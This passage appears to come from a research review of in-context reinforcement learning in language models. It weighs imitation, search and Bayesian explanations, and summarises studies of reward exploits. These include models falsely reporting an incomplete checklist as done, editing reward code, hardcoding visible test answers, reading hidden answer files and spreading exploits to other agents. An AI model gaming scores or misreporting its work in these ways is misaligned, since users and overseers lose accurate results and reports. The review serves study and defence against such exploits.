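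*Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) relies more on the model. Each past trajectory in the prompt begins with its total reward. The program then writes a higher reward, and the model continues from there. In one robot task, the prompt held four paths that stopped 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way to a cup, and the model had to produce one worth 100 points. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 could do this to some extent, but a clear pattern in the prompt was crucial. A model may be able to do this task by extending the series of ever-longer paths, without using the rewards.

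When the starting attempts were random walks on a nine-by-nine grid, the models couldn't immediately produce a better one, but the largest consistently reached the goal within 50 episodes once the program kept the highest-reward walks and sorted them. Smaller models tended to repeat the mediocre walks in their prompts.

Direct ICRL usually has no such selection, so hill-climbing by the program can't explain the gains in Song and colleagues' runs or in Kwon and colleagues' main runs. Song and colleagues' exploration-only version, which also left out the rewards, had a much lower best-so-far score than the full method. Generating varied attempts and picking the best is therefore not enough to explain their result.

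### Controls that separate the model from the loop

In systems where the program does select, researchers can independently change what it selects and what the model sees. The table gives the expected results if only one of these matters.

| Change to an OPRO-style loop | If the program's selection produces the gain | If the model's use of scores produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the scores, keep the order | Little change | Some loss, since the order still gives the ranking |
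| Shuffle the order, keep the scores | Little change | Little change |
| Hide the scores and shuffle the order | Little change | Large loss |
| Show random past attempts with true scores | Most of the gain disappears | Much of the gain remains |
| Show the worst attempts with true scores | New attempts get worse | New attempts still improve, but more slowly |

Yang and colleagues' results do not fully match either column. Hiding the scores worsened performance, which supports the model's role in the search, but so did shuffling the order, which neither column predicts. A tendency to copy from the end of the prompt would explain the second result. Hiding the scores and shuffling the order at once would be more informative than either alone, because the model would then have no information about which of the selected solutions was better.

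Comparing selected attempts with random ones in the prompt is fair only if both conditions use the same amount of compute. The random attempts should be about as long as the ones they replace, since longer prompts use more compute and may contain more useful material. Independent sampling needs no history in the prompt, so it should get extra attempts until it has used the same number of tokens.

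The final solutions also need fresh scores, because a program that keeps the highest of many noisy scores selects partly for luck. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a search raised a prompt's score on a reasoning task from 0.40 to 0.80 on the examples used for selection, but only from 0.20 to 0.50 on new ones. When Gideoni and colleagues used search methods to design multi-step procedures for answering mathematics questions, accuracy fell by more than 10 points between selection and testing. The accuracy of a majority vote fell by about 5 points, probably because the test questions were harder.

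Histories diverge in full runs, so researchers should also run a test with a fixed prompt. They could save one list of 20 solutions from the middle of a run, swap the scores among them, and sample several hundred next proposals from each version. If the proposals are the same with true and swapped scores, but full runs improve whenever the program selects, the program is doing the learning.

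## Is the model inferring which task it faces?

In a search loop, the surrounding program can separate good attempts from bad ones without the model's help. In the Bayesian account, the model does this itself, using the attempts and rewards in its prompt to infer which of the many tasks it learned in pretraining it now faces.

### From a prior to an action

Bayesian inference starts from a prior p(z), the probability that a learner gives to each possible task *z* before seeing any evidence. The likelihood p(D | z) is the probability of the history *D* if *z* is the task. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, or updated belief, on which the learner then acts:

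p(z | D) = p(D | z) p(z) / p(D).

The model's belief about which task it faces can change quickly. If two tasks start out equally likely and each example in the prompt is twice as probable under the first as under the second, ten examples make the odds 1,024 to 1 in favor of the first.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that ordinary pretraining could give a language model a prior without anyone programming it in. In the paper's theory, each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", drawn from a prior. The concept sets the parameters of a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unseen states and emits a token at each one. To predict such documents well, a language model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. Its prediction averages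 over all the concepts that remain possible, weighted by their probabilities given the text. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". The examples point to the biography concept, because biographies tend to go from a name to a nationality.

Prompts don't look much like training documents, however. A real biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the model's top prediction is still the best possible if each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. The proof also assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, that the prompt's concept is among those in training, and that the separator between examples doesn't favour a wrong concept too strongly.

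Xie and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic documents of this kind. The networks learned in context, and did better with more and longer examples. This ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory doesn't explain.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this is not a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts. ICRL also differs from the theory because the theory's examples come from the task itself and are correct, whereas the attempts in an ICRL prompt come from the model and are often wrong.

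### The two buttons with a prior

Rewards are one more kind of evidence in this calculation. In the two-button history, A gave no reward on three presses and B gave a reward of 1 on its only press. Suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every reward probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely for each button. After *k* rewards in *n* presses, the belief becomes Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), with an average of (1 + *k*)/(2 + *n*). The belief about A is now Beta(1, 4), which averages 0.20, and the belief about B is Beta(2, 1), which averages 0.67.

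Thompson sampling, which researchers also call posterior sampling, draws one payout rate for each button from these beliefs and presses the button with the higher draw. It therefore presses B with exactly the probability that B is the better button:

P(B better) = ∫₀¹ 2x [1 − (1 − x)⁴] dx = 14/15.

Here 2*x* is the density of B's payout rate at *x*, and the expression in brackets is the probability that A's rate is below *x*. The learner still tries A about once in 15 presses, and will try it less often if A keeps failing.

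Flipping the rewards changes the beliefs to Beta(4, 1) for A and Beta(1, 2) for B, and the learner now presses A with probability 14/15. So a Bayesian learner can respond to reward. Kwon and colleagues found that flipping the rewards barely changed the improvement, which is as much evidence against this learner as against Q-learning.

With a strong prior, a Bayesian learner can make the same choice as a model that copies the most common press. If the learner begins with Beta(18, 2) for A, as it might if A had a promising name, its expected payout for A starts at 0.90 and is still 0.78 after three failures. A therefore stays ahead of B whether the rewards are true or flipped, as it does for the copier. Their preferences would diverge after an eighth failure, when A's average falls below B's and the Bayesian learner prefers B, while the copier, having seen eight presses of A, prefers A even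 more strongly.

This flexibility is also a weakness of the account. Almost any insensitivity to reward is consistent with some prior, so the claim that the model is Bayesian predicts little until someone measures the prior separately.

### Whose choices are in the prompt?

The 14/15 calculation used only the rewards. It didn't account for somebody choosing A three times out of four, which would matter a great deal if they knew which button was better.

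*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead a model trained to predict experts. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box, and the model learns to predict records of the expert's choices and their results. The model then has to choose without being told where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. In all its training data, a choice of box 1 meant that the prize was there, so it predicts a prize with certainty, though the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

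The mistake lies in one term of Bayes' rule. For a task θ, an action *a* and an outcome *o*, the model computes

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor, P(a | θ), treats the action as evidence of what the actor knew. This is correct for an expert's actions but not for the model's own, so the model should drop the factor when it acts and learn only from the outcome. Ortega and colleagues show that a model is doing Thompson sampling if it updates this way and then acts as the expert would under the model's updated belief.

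The effect can be large in the two-button example. Suppose the better button gives a reward 75% of the time and the worse one 25%, either button is equally likely to be the better one, and an expert would press the better one 90% of the time. The true rewards then favour B by 81 to 1, while the presses favour A by 81 to 1 if an expert made them. The table gives the resulting probability that B is better.

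| Rewards in the prompt | Presses treated as the model's own | Presses treated as an expert's |
|---|---|---|
| True | 98.8% | 50% |
| None | 50% | 1.2% |
| Flipped | 1.2% | 0.02% |

Models in both columns follow Bayes' rule. A model in the first column learns from reward, while a model in the second strongly favors whatever appears most often in the prompt and is hard to distinguish from an imitator when the rewards are removed. So the Bayesian account doesn't settle the dispute between reward learning and imitation unless it specifies what the model treats its history as.

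A language model may mistake its own actions for evidence about the task, as a model imitating an expert can, because people who write about a task often know more about it than the preceding text reveals. According to Ortega and colleagues, asking for a high return, as in *Decision Transformer*, has the same flaw because the model treats the requested return as evidence about the task, even though someone simply chose it.

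*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports that enough training on interactions with an environment overcame these delusions without an expert's help. Many language models are now trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs, which might have a similar effect, though that experiment didn't test it.

### A network trained to guess the best action

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) built a network, the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), that should behave as the table's first column describes. Each training example contains a current state and a record of interactions with a randomly drawn task. Its label is the best action in that state, which the researchers can work out because they know the task. The network learns to predict the label from the record.

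When the record leaves the task uncertain, the most accurate prediction gives each action the probability that it is the best one. After the two-button history, with uniform priors, an ideally trained DPT would give B a probability of 14/15. Sampling an action from its output is then Thompson sampling, although nobody trained it to explore.

In problems with five noisy options, DPT's regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. In a dark ten-by-ten room with a hidden goal, Lee and colleagues gave DPT records of random wandering with an average return of 1.1, and DPT achieved a return of 61.5. DPT could also outperform the algorithm that produced its records. When the options shared a hidden structure that this algorithm ignored, DPT learned to use the structure and came close to the performance of an algorithm that had been given it.

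Lee and colleagues prove that DPT produces exactly the same distribution of behaviour as posterior sampling under the following conditions:

- The network fits the training distribution perfectly, and the training data cover every situation that can arise.
- The actions in the records depend only on what had happened so far in the record, never on hidden knowledge of the task. Lee and colleagues call such data "compliant".
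- In tasks with several steps, the network also trains on the earlier states and best actions within the episode. The version in their experiments left this out, so for those tasks it only approximates the theorem.

Compliance rules out the kind of expert that Ortega and colleagues describe. If a knowledgeable person chose the recorded actions, the network should treat those actions as hints about the task. Lee and colleagues trained a second network on records that included some expert choices. It behaved quite differently, more like a cautious algorithm that avoids options with little evidence behind them.

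Their regret bound also weakens as the tasks in use differ more from those in training. It is proportional to the largest ratio between a task's probability in use and its probability in training, so it gives no guarantee for a task that training never included. The theorem doesn't apply to general-purpose language models, because their pretraining has no best-action labels and includes plenty of text by experts.

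### Two tests of Bayesian belief

One constraint on a Bayesian learner, whatever its prior, is that the order of observations can't matter if they are independent given the task, as with the two buttons. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, any predictor that gives every ordering of a sequence the same probability is equivalent, under mild conditions, to a Bayesian one with some prior.

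The martingale property concerns what happens when a model extends its own data. Beliefs should not drift on average, because imagined observations contain no new information. B's expected payout is 2/3. If the learner imagines another press of B, it wins with probability 2/3, which raises the estimate to 3/4, and loses with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The average is

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3,

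the same as before.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran martingale tests on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. They gave each model 50 flips of a biased coin, let it generate more, and compared the results with a Bayesian reference model's. With 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 often didn't. With 100, violations were more frequent. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test that used descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

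The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than the others because, as Falck and colleagues note, a model may be approximately Bayesian at each step and still occasionally go off course. With a 1% chance of this per flip, 22% of the 25-flip continuations and 63% of the 100-flip continuations would go wrong somewhere. The researchers limited the length of the continuations and removed outliers to reduce the problem. None of these tests involved actions or rewards.

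Chen and colleagues tested DPT and two variants of it. Their reordering test ruled out exact Thompson sampling in these networks, which were trained for ICRL. They also replaced each option's rewards with different numbers that had the same average, which shouldn't affect a Bayesian learner in the problems they used. DPT's choices shifted systematically under both changes, at every length of history. Without information about position, the network couldn't respond to order, but it still failed the replacement test, so sensitivity to order can't be the whole explanation.

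DPT predicts only actions, so it can't extend its own data, as the martingale test requires. Chen and colleagues therefore added a part that predicts rewards. One variant, which predicts the best action and that action's reward, failed every martingale test, but a perfect Bayesian would probably fail too with this design. In the two-button example, A's expected payout is 0.20 overall but 0.43 if A is the better button. A network trained on the rewards of best actions will generate rewards averaging 0.43 whenever it picks A, so its belief that A is better will drift upwards. The training labels thus cause the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

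The other variant learns to predict the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling, which avoids the problem. It failed in all but two of the settings, even though its regret in one family of problems closely followed that of Thompson sampling.

Chen and colleagues tested only small transformers trained on bandit problems, not general language models. Each of their tests used 5,000 samples, enough to detect very small deviations. The tiny p-values therefore make it nearly certain that the deviations are real, but the deviations may still be small.

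### How costly are the violations?

Later defenders of the Bayesian reading mostly accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian and ask how far off they are. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure the distance in bits of prediction error, a scale on which guessing a fair coin costs 1 bit per flip. If *b* is the Bayesian prediction, *q* the model's prediction for one ordering of the examples, and q̄ its average prediction over all orderings, then

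average of KL(b ‖ q) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J.

KL is the extra loss from using the model's prediction instead of the Bayesian one, and J, which is never negative, is the part of that loss due to order. A model that is sensitive to order can't be exactly Bayesian, but if J is small, this sensitivity adds little loss.

After 256 observations, Qwen2.5-7B's excess loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for a biased coin and 0.039 bits for a choice among four symbols. The 14-billion-parameter version roughly halved both. In these tests, Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% uniform guessing into the models' predictions, which protects against very large losses.

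After so many observations, though, predicting the observed frequencies does just as well. The two predictions differ when there are few observations, because raw frequencies give a probability of zero to any symbol that hasn't occurred yet. In those cases the models were much closer to the Bayesian prediction. But adding one to every count fitted about equally well, and this rule is the uniform-prior formula from the two-button example. A model could follow it without representing any belief about payout rates.

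An intervention supports the slightly stronger claim that Qwen keeps a running count and uses it to predict the next flip. Chlon and colleagues took the part of the model's internal activity that encodes the counts in one prompt and inserted it while the model processed another prompt with different counts. This restored 85% to 88% of the difference in the model's predictions, while random substitutions of the same size had almost no effect.

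Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models start with a bias towards heads and often disregard a statement of the coin's true bias, but do respond to examples. They showed the models 100 flips from a coin whose chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating didn't fit the predictions well. A version that shrinks old evidence by a factor γ at each flip fitted much better:

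α ← γα + 1 for heads, β ← γβ + 1 for tails,

where the predicted chance of heads is α/(α + β).

The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, depending on the model. In a long sequence, the latest flip accounts for a share 1 − γ of the estimate, which is 9% for the model with the longest memory and 69% for the one with the shortest. Discounting older flips is sensible when a coin may change, but a model that gives the latest flip 69% of the weight is close to just repeating it. Gupta and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models are explicitly Bayesian.

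The closest agreement with Bayes' rule comes from small transformers trained for the purpose. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses tasks whose correct posterior is known and which the networks can't have memorised. The transformers matched the posterior to within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits, while simpler networks of similar capacity without attention were far less accurate. This is compatible with the findings of Chen and colleagues, who used different tasks and tested for any systematic deviation instead of measuring how much it worsened predictions. *Position* (2026), which argues for Bayesian methods in coordinating AI agents, suggests that such mixed results reflect differences in training data and prompts, and that models may be Bayesian only in some conditions.

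### Does this compete with reward learning?

The two accounts are partly about different things. The reward-learning account describes which information the model uses to choose its actions, while the Bayesian account describes how the choice should depend on that information. Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't require the network to represent a belief about the task. A Thompson sampler uses rewards to decide what to repeat, avoid and explore, so it fits both accounts. If a language model chose actions this way, that would support calling ICRL reinforcement learning.

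The accounts do conflict over entirely new tasks. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero, so rewards can only select among tasks that the prior includes, a limit Q-learning doesn't have. How much this matters depends on how broad the prior is. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes trained transformers as moving between two Bayesian predictors as the amount of training and the variety of tasks change. One has a prior over only the tasks seen in training, and the other has a prior over the whole range from which those tasks came. With the narrower prior, a model would recognise old tasks from their rewards, while with the broader one it could learn a new task of a familiar type.

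They also differ on choices that come without rewards. An experiment could keep the two-button history and its true rewards, and change only one sentence to say that either a random device or someone who knew the payouts chose the buttons. With the numbers in the table, a Bayesian model should put the probability that B is better near 1 if the device chose and near one half if the informed person did. Q-learning would favour B equally in both versions, and a copier would favour A in both. Language models may well be sensitive to this kind of information, since Claude's unequal learning from good and bad results disappeared when Schubert and colleagues' prompt attributed the choices to someone else.

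## How readily would such learners exploit a flawed reward?

A model that infers its task from rewards can infer the wrong task if the rewards are faulty. Faulty rewards can also mislead a model that repeats whatever earned the most, or a program that keeps the highest-scoring attempt. The result in each case is a reward exploit, meaning behaviour that scores well without achieving what the reward's designers wanted. For example, a coding model might write a program that stores the answers to the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

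An exploit has to appear once before anything can make it more common. The four accounts of ICRL make different predictions about both steps.

### Finding an exploit and adopting it

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model with no history in its prompt tries an exploit in 2% of episodes. The chance that at least one of *n* independent episodes contains it is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which comes to 18% for 10 episodes and 64% for 50. As with any best-so-far score, this rise doesn't require the model to learn anything.

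An unfiltered imitator can repeat an exploit that it first produced by chance. Suppose that it copies a random attempt from its prompt half the time and otherwise makes a fresh one, which has a 2% chance of being an exploit. If its first attempt was an exploit, its second will be one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 51%. But most runs begin with honest attempts, which the model copies just as readily. Averaged over all runs, the exploit rate therefore stays at 2%, with the exploits concentrated in a few runs.

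Filtering changes this. Suppose the exploit always passes the filter and honest attempts pass 10% of the time. A model that imitates only what passed multiplies the odds of the exploit by ten each round, so the exploit's share of attempts rises from 2% to 17%, 67%, and then 95%. If honest attempts pass 90% of the time, three rounds raise it only to 2.7%. Filtered imitation is therefore much more dangerous on tasks the model finds hard.

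A reward learner can build an exploit one step at a time if each step raises the score. Suppose an exploit needs three changes, each of which turns up in a tenth of attempts. All three will turn up together in about one attempt in a thousand. If each change raises the score a little and the learner keeps it, finding them one at a time takes about 30 attempts on average. A hill-climbing program can do the same by keeping the best candidate. If only the complete exploit raises the score, the learner has no partial successes to build on, and only the low scores of its honest attempts can push it towards something new.

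On the search account, the model's own tendencies hardly matter. If the model produces an exploit only 2% of the time but the exploit outscores everything else, a program that picks the best of 50 candidates will return it 64% of the time, without the model becoming any more likely to produce it.

A Bayesian model may adopt an exploit because it concludes that the exploit is what the user wants. Suppose it initially assigns a 1% probability to the plain reading of the task being wrong, and that an honest attempt would score badly 90% of the time if that reading is wrong and 20% of the time if it is right. Three bad scores raise the probability to 48%, and a fourth raises it to 81%. The model could also conclude that the scorer is broken. Its behavior would then depend on whether it is trying to satisfy the user or the scorer.

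To show that a model learned an exploit from reward, an experiment needs the same controls as for any other improvement: a repeated-sampling baseline, a version with no rewards, and a version with random rewards.

### Reflection after a low score

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question. In its main task, a user asks the model to check that a list of preparations for an expensive experiment is complete. Some of the items were the model's responsibility, and it is now too late to do them. Falsely reporting the list as complete earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns −1. After each low score, the program prompts the model to reflect on how it could do better, and the model tries again with its earlier attempts and reflections in the prompt.

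GPT-4o-mini never gave a false report in 10,240 single attempts, but did so in 2% of 512 runs with reflection. For GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, reflection raised the rate from just above zero to as much as 97%. These models are now old, and the researchers ran only 32 rollouts for each o1 model.

Retrying alone can't explain the increase. GPT-4o gave a false report in 0.2% of single attempts and o1-mini in 1.1%, so the chance of at least one false report in ten independent attempts would be about 2% and 10%. But McKee-Reid and colleagues did not test the loop with random rewards or no rewards, so the request to reflect and improve could have caused the increase by itself.

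Copying alone would not explain how the models found the exploit. Every honest attempt earned the same −1, and each run ended at the first success, so the prompt never held a successful attempt to copy or a partial success to build on. Reward learning and Bayesian inference remain possible explanations. The prompt told the models that the highest scores go to helpful, correct and harmless answers, so a low score for an honest report gave them reason to suspect that they had misunderstood something. In some runs, the model responded by trying to complete the missing items after all.

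In the reflection loop, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini ever edited the code that computes the reward, the most serious exploit in the study. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on high-scoring attempts from such loops, it did edit that code, though rarely, in two of three training runs. It never did so after training on high-scoring single attempts. This fine-tuning is filtered imitation in the weights, and because only exploits earned high rewards on these tasks, the model was trained to imitate only exploits.

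Kwon and colleagues' finding that rewards have little effect covers only direct ICRL, which uses no written reflections, so it doesn't contradict any of this. When they replaced the raw attempts with a written reflection, the model's outputs matched an earlier attempt only about 12% of the time, less often than with no history. A model that copies raw attempts may behave quite differently when its prompt includes a written explanation of why it failed.

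### When the judge is the same model

In many loops the reward comes from a language model, which is easier to exploit than a unit test. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one instance of GPT-3.5 rewrite 23 human-written college application essays five times each, while another instance supplied scores and written advice. They varied how many earlier rounds each instance could see. Three human readers scored each version by the same criteria, without seeing the others.

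The judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The gap between the two was smaller with GPT-4. It was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of history.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge came to share the same misreadings of the criteria. But when the same model scored the essays without any history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited a general weakness in the model's judgement, these scores should have been inflated too. The inflation seems to have come more from the judge seeing the history than from the writer learning to produce misleading essays. The experiment also had no version with random scores or with advice alone, so it is weak evidence that the writer learned from reward.

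Pan and colleagues contrast their essay study with a paper from the same year by Alexander Pan and others, *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In that paper, a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic, according to simulated human readers. The toxicity is a harmful side effect of pursuing a reward that omits something important, whereas the essay study compared two measures of the same goal. To attribute the toxicity to learning from reward, researchers would need to know whether it also rises when the engagement figures are random, because repeated rewriting might make tweets more extreme anyway.

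### Newer models and wrong feedback

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) include a control of this kind in *COBALT*. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four smaller models 184 programming problems in which they had swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests, so that a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one test its program had failed and could revise the program.

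When the visible tests were flawed, every model's success rate on the hidden tests, which were all correct, fell over successive attempts. Claude's rate kept falling, whereas it kept rising when the visible tests were correct. The change in success rate therefore depended on the content of the feedback, not just on having another try. GPT-5 tended to satisfy whichever test it had seen last, then undo that revision when a correct test appeared.

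For most models, the most common error was solving a different problem from the one described, at 40% to 70% of errors. Writing the expected answer directly into the program was relatively rare. Chen and colleagues explain that the models often inferred that they had misread the problem. The Bayesian account predicts this, and a model that follows a test over its own reading of the problem isn't necessarily gaming the test. But a test with an expected output carries far more information than a score, so the experiment doesn't show that a low score would have the same effect.

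In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games, such as a file containing the answer, and automatically recorded when a model used one. In one experiment, GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten word-guessing games, with all the earlier games in the prompt. The models often played several games before first opening the file, but once a model had opened it, it almost always opened it again.

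The delay before the first exploit could be due to chance, as in the 2% example. Some first uses may also have been exploratory, since the prompt didn't forbid reading files. The model did adopt the exploit after that, perhaps because it had learned that opening the file leads to a win, because it was copying its previous game, or because it had already found where the answer was. Changing the recorded win to a loss would help to separate these explanations. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never opened the file in this setting.

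In single games, with no earlier games to learn from, most models used the shortcuts more often as the games became harder. Hard tasks are therefore riskier in two ways, since a model is more likely to produce a first exploit and has fewer honest successes to learn from instead.

### Exploits as examples

The clearest recent evidence for filtered imitation comes from Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They first trained small models until the models often passed programming tests by interfering with the testing process. They then gave other models 3, 5 or 10 of the small models' passing programs for reference, always from different problems. The table shows how often the programs these other models wrote contained a confirmed exploit, meaning a program used a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed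 a stricter check.

| Model | Exploit resembling ordinary test code: 3 examples (%) | 10 examples (%) | Exploit that looks out of place: 3 examples (%) | 10 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 21.4 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 8.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
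| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Small models that had gone through only part of the training served as a control. When their programs were used as examples, new models produced almost no exploits, so the exploits in the other examples must have made the difference. The new models didn't need to learn from any reward of their own, because the researchers had already found the exploits and a filter that accepted every passing program had let them into the examples. The large differences between models also show that copying isn't automatic. Some weak models may have been unable to reproduce the trick, but that is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's behavior.

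Hu and colleagues also passed programs along a chain, with each model's passing programs serving as examples for the next. Suppose that each model sees *k* examples, copies an exploit with probability θ if one of them contains it, and passes honestly with probability *u*. When exploits are rare, their share *x* of the passing programs changes at each step to roughly

x_next ≈ (kθ/u) x.

With five examples and θ = 10%, the share shrinks by more than a third at each step if *u* is 80%, but grows by two thirds if *u* is 30%. The experiments fit this pattern. Over the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits. On problems that a model solved honestly no more than half the time, exploits persisted in several chains after the original source was gone, and one kind became more common with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The programs in those chains also included more frequent and more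 persuasive justifications for the exploit, so a reviewer who relied on them might have found later copies harder to catch.

Agents can also pick up exploits from their own memories. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes agents that relied on simple habits associated with past success, even when these were bad for the user. Without memory, none of the models did anything unsafe in these tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a sharp rise in exploits when 11 models doing simulated work in sales, service, medicine and finance stored their successful trajectories. The comparison with no memory shows that the stored attempts matter, but not whether the recorded outcomes matter too. Testing that would require the same memories with different outcomes attached.

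### When the program selects the exploit

Selection can spread an exploit even if the model treats it like any other program. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 runs in which GPT-5 mini rewrote programs and a search method chose which to develop further. On a scheduling task, one method's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best from independent sampling. That program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, but the scorer accepted it. Counting only programs that scheduled every transaction reduced the ratio to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit.

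This study compared search with repeated sampling, using equal numbers of tokens, and showed that the apparent advantage of search came almost entirely from the exploit. It doesn't show that the model learned to pursue the score, because the program did the selecting.

Search can discard honest work in favour of an exploit. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to build large programs, then compared their scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden tests of the same requirements. In one search, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that stored the answers to the visible tests, and the search kept this program instead because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed 0% of the hidden ones. Longer searches didn't reliably narrow the gap between visible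 and hidden scores. Deliberate exploits caused less than half of the gap. More often, the agents had built features that worked separately but not together.

An exploit can arise without cleverness, and without any model learning from reward or copying an earlier exploit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which one language model rewrote the instructions for another, the judge, which rated the quality of code on a scale of 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the instructions with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the program then entered a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was slightly closer to the human ratings than the judge had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program adopted the placeholder.

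Weak reward learning in the model therefore doesn't make the whole loop safe. A program can delete every score from the prompt and still use the reward to choose which attempts the model sees next, or which answer the user receives.

Selection doesn't always favour exploits, though. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a series of agents that a program selected by a numerical grade. On 38 test cases of a kind not used in the selection, the rate of exploits fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% and then 32% for later ones. The grade used for selection was separate from the feedback the agents saw while working, which may be why the selection didn't reward exploits. The sample is small, and the researchers couldn't identify which changes to the agents lowered the rate.

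### Matching the safeguard to the learner

If a system improves mainly by imitation, the most useful safeguard is to check attempts before they enter its memory. A high score isn't enough, since exploits score well by definition. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a search system in which a separate agent inspects each program that passes the tests. Programs it flags as exploits can't be used as the basis for later ones. Hu and colleagues found that review by the coding model itself or by a separate model reduced the number of exploits in the final programs, but the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Those rejections matter particularly for imitation, because genuine solutions dilute the exploits that a reviewer misses.

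Limiting retries helps most when the exploit turns up by chance. If each attempt has a 2% chance of finding an exploit, one would turn up in 6% of runs with three attempts and 64% of runs with 50. Wahi's current system allows three revisions after each kind of rejection and then restores the last version that worked. A limit helps less if a model can reason its way to an exploit after one or two low scores, or if the program carries successful attempts over into later runs.

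A model that learns from reward, or infers its task from it, needs a better reward, and one option is to have the model repair the scoring criteria. In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) gave models written criteria with deliberate flaws, and the models exploited the flaws in 50% to 70% of cases. He then had each model criticise its own answer, rewrite the criteria to remove the flaw and answer again, which reduced exploitation by over 90%. The models could read the flaws in the criteria and didn't have to discover them from scores. A flaw hidden in a scoring program would be harder for a model to repair.

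Telling models not to exploit the reward also helps. In Roth and colleagues' games, an explicit ban lowered the rate of exploitation for every model but did not eliminate it. Training can also make models less willing to follow bad feedback. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B without examples that had wrong tests, the number of exploits they identified rose from 229 to 855. Adding such examples to the training reduced it to 85, but the model then did slightly worse on a separate set of problems with correct tests, apparently because it had become more reluctant to take advice.

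When a program does the selecting, the scoring and selection code need the closest inspection. Oved and colleagues caught the scheduling exploit by rerunning the winning programs and counting the transactions. Wahi lets fixed mechanical checks overrule a language model's approval and keeps some test cases out of the loop. Wahi also includes a few cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

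Adding more visible tests is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Users of AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs, also had trouble anticipating exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that a language model reviewed their scoring rules beforehand and caught many common flaws, but new exploits still often appeared during the search.
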